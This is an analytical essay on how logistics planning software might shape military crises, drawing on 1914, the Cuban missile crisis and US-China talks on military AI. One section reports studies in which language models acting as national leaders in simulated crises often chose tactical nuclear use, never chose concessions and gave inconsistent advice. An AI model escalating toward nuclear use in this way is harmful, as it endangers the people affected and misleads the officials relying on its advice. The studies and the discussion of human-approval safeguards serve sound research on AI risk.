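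That day the Kaiser wrongly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, and he asked Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that the army could not improvise a deployment on that scale. In 1913 his staff had stopped updating its plan for an eastern deployment. The head of the railway section later wrote a book to show that the trains could have been turned round.

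Planning software might have given both rulers the choice they asked for, because a staff that can plan a workable partial mobilisation overnight does not have to tell its ruler that the only options are full mobilisation or none. But faster railways would also have left less time for telegrams between capitals, and the Kaiser dropped his idea within hours when London corrected the misunderstanding.

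Historians dispute how much the timetables mattered. Marc Trachtenberg argues that leaders in Berlin and St Petersburg understood that mobilising meant war and decided to do it anyway. A forum on his work at the scholarly site H-Diplo/ISSF adds that the danger of war created much of the pressure to compromise, so the approach of war could not be separated from diplomacy. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls the timetable theory mistaken and says historians now give more weight to German responsibility.

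*Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) puts more weight on beliefs. Europeans increasingly thought attackers would have the advantage and wars would be short, and largely overlooked contrary evidence from the American Civil War and later conflicts. Germany's chancellor expected a "brief storm". If Van Evera is right, a timetable is most dangerous when leaders already think speed will win the war. The modern equivalent would be a government that believed its planning software could bring a quick victory.

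### The Cuban missile crisis

Cuba in 1962 is a better test for navies, because both sides had to move forces by sea. Over the summer and early autumn, Soviet merchant ships carried more than 40,000 troops to Cuba, along with nuclear missiles. American analysts saw many of the ships, but in September they judged that Moscow was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba, and mistook an exceptional deployment for ordinary military aid.

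Faster image analysis would have helped only a little. The United States flew no spy planes over the key part of the island for more than a month, partly because of bad weather and partly because officials feared Cuba would shoot one down. A plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and analysts identified them within a day, so the main delay was in getting the pictures.

President John F. Kennedy spent almost a week discussing the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba before he announced a naval blockade. The blockade let him apply pressure without bombing the missile sites, and it gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to withdraw. The fleet could maintain it easily because Cuba was close to American ports. The case supports the argument that a fleet's endurance can make a crisis safer, although the same blockade would have been harder to maintain far from home ports.

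The blockade also produced the kind of accident that Posen later described. On 27 October, American warships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had told Moscow that such charges were a signal to surface, but the submarine crews later said that the message never reached them. Witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to using the torpedo.

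Kennedy had recently read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how the war of 1914 began. *The National Interest* considers the book's timetable argument mistaken but says the book was of considerable value during the crisis. Leaders who fear losing control may take more care to keep it, even if the history behind their fear is wrong.

### Language models in simulated crises

A staff that uses a language model to plan supplies may also ask it what to do next in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions but did not have to follow them.

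Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. The program also replaced some choices with more aggressive ones to simulate accidents, which occurred in 86 per cent of games. Only the affected player knew that the action was unintended.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. If its game against itself counts twice, it used nuclear weapons in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne cautions that the deadline games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. The result is still relevant to fleets, because a supply forecast can give leaders a deadline, such as nine days until their ships must leave.

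*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording, and asked eight models each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Almost all of these were threats. The model that chose nuclear use most often, a different version of Gemini, did so only 1.9 per cent of the time.

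At that rate, a model making 15 unrelated choices would use nuclear weapons in about a quarter of games, far less often than Payne's models did. The two studies used different models, but the form of the test probably matters too. Payne's models faced an opponent that reacted and remembered, while each of Jensen's questions was separate from the others. A navy should not treat either figure as the rate at which a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis.

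The finding of inconsistency may be more useful to planners. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. An officer who asked the same model again a minute later might get conflicting advice. Asking several times at least shows how much the advice varies.

Both studies test crisis decisions rather than supply planning, so no model had to schedule an oiler or judge whether a stockpile was routine. A more relevant experiment would give models shipping records from past exercises and from the weeks before real attacks, with names and dates changed so the models could not recognise the events. Researchers could then measure how often each model mistook an exercise for an attack, and whether officers who read its answers made better judgements than those who did not.

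### What the safeguards cover

Human approval is the simplest safeguard, but it can easily become meaningless. If a program proposes 200 movements a day and one officer must approve them all in an eight-hour shift, the officer has less than two and a half minutes for each. It would be better to let routine food deliveries through quickly and send a senior officer the movements that a rival might mistake for war preparations, such as ammunition going forward or a sudden charter of many tankers. If this review takes a day, it also gives the rival an extra day of warning.

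Governments' promises so far barely apply to such movements. As Jensen and colleagues note, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those promises do not cover a program that decides where to store fuel, even if its plan later limits leaders' choices.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed a broader principle in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Taken literally, this would include the choice of port for a tanker. But Bessent also described the agreement as a ban on launching major military operations without human involvement, which would leave out nearly all logistics. He did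 not mention supply software. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

The United States and China had held a first dialogue on AI by late September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At their summit that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (China Military, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026).

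The US-China alert channel might help if a model malfunctioned. Lim and Kok (2026) describe the original proposal as a way to report AI incidents that threaten national security, and identify mistrust as an obstacle (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). In September it was still unclear which incidents would qualify, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reports that Bessent had given no start date or procedure by 11 November.

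If a planning program sent five American tankers towards Taiwan by mistake, Washington could try to use the channel to explain, but this would work only if Beijing believed that the movement was an error. A mistake caused by an ordinary optimiser or a false stock record might not count as an AI incident, even though the tankers would look just as threatening.

A military agreement would fit this problem better. At the September summit, the two armed forces also promised a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". In mid-November, the Russian magazine *Profile*, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks. The memorandum would be most useful if it gave naval commanders a direct way to ask about an unexpected build-up and required an answer within hours.

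Governments can also announce large movements in advance. Schelling argued in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005, reprinted from 1960) that cooperating with a potential enemy could improve a country's own military position. European states, the United States and the Soviet Union put this into practice in the Stockholm agreement of 1986, which required 42 days' notice of large land exercises in Europe but mostly left out naval activity.

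A naval version would have to avoid revealing to an enemy where the oilers are. The two sides could announce the total fuel and ammunition moving into a region, the purpose and the end date, but keep ports and routes secret. They could use satellites to check roughly whether the number of ships matched the announcement. A government planning a surprise attack might lie, but it would then have to keep its preparations small enough to match its announcement.
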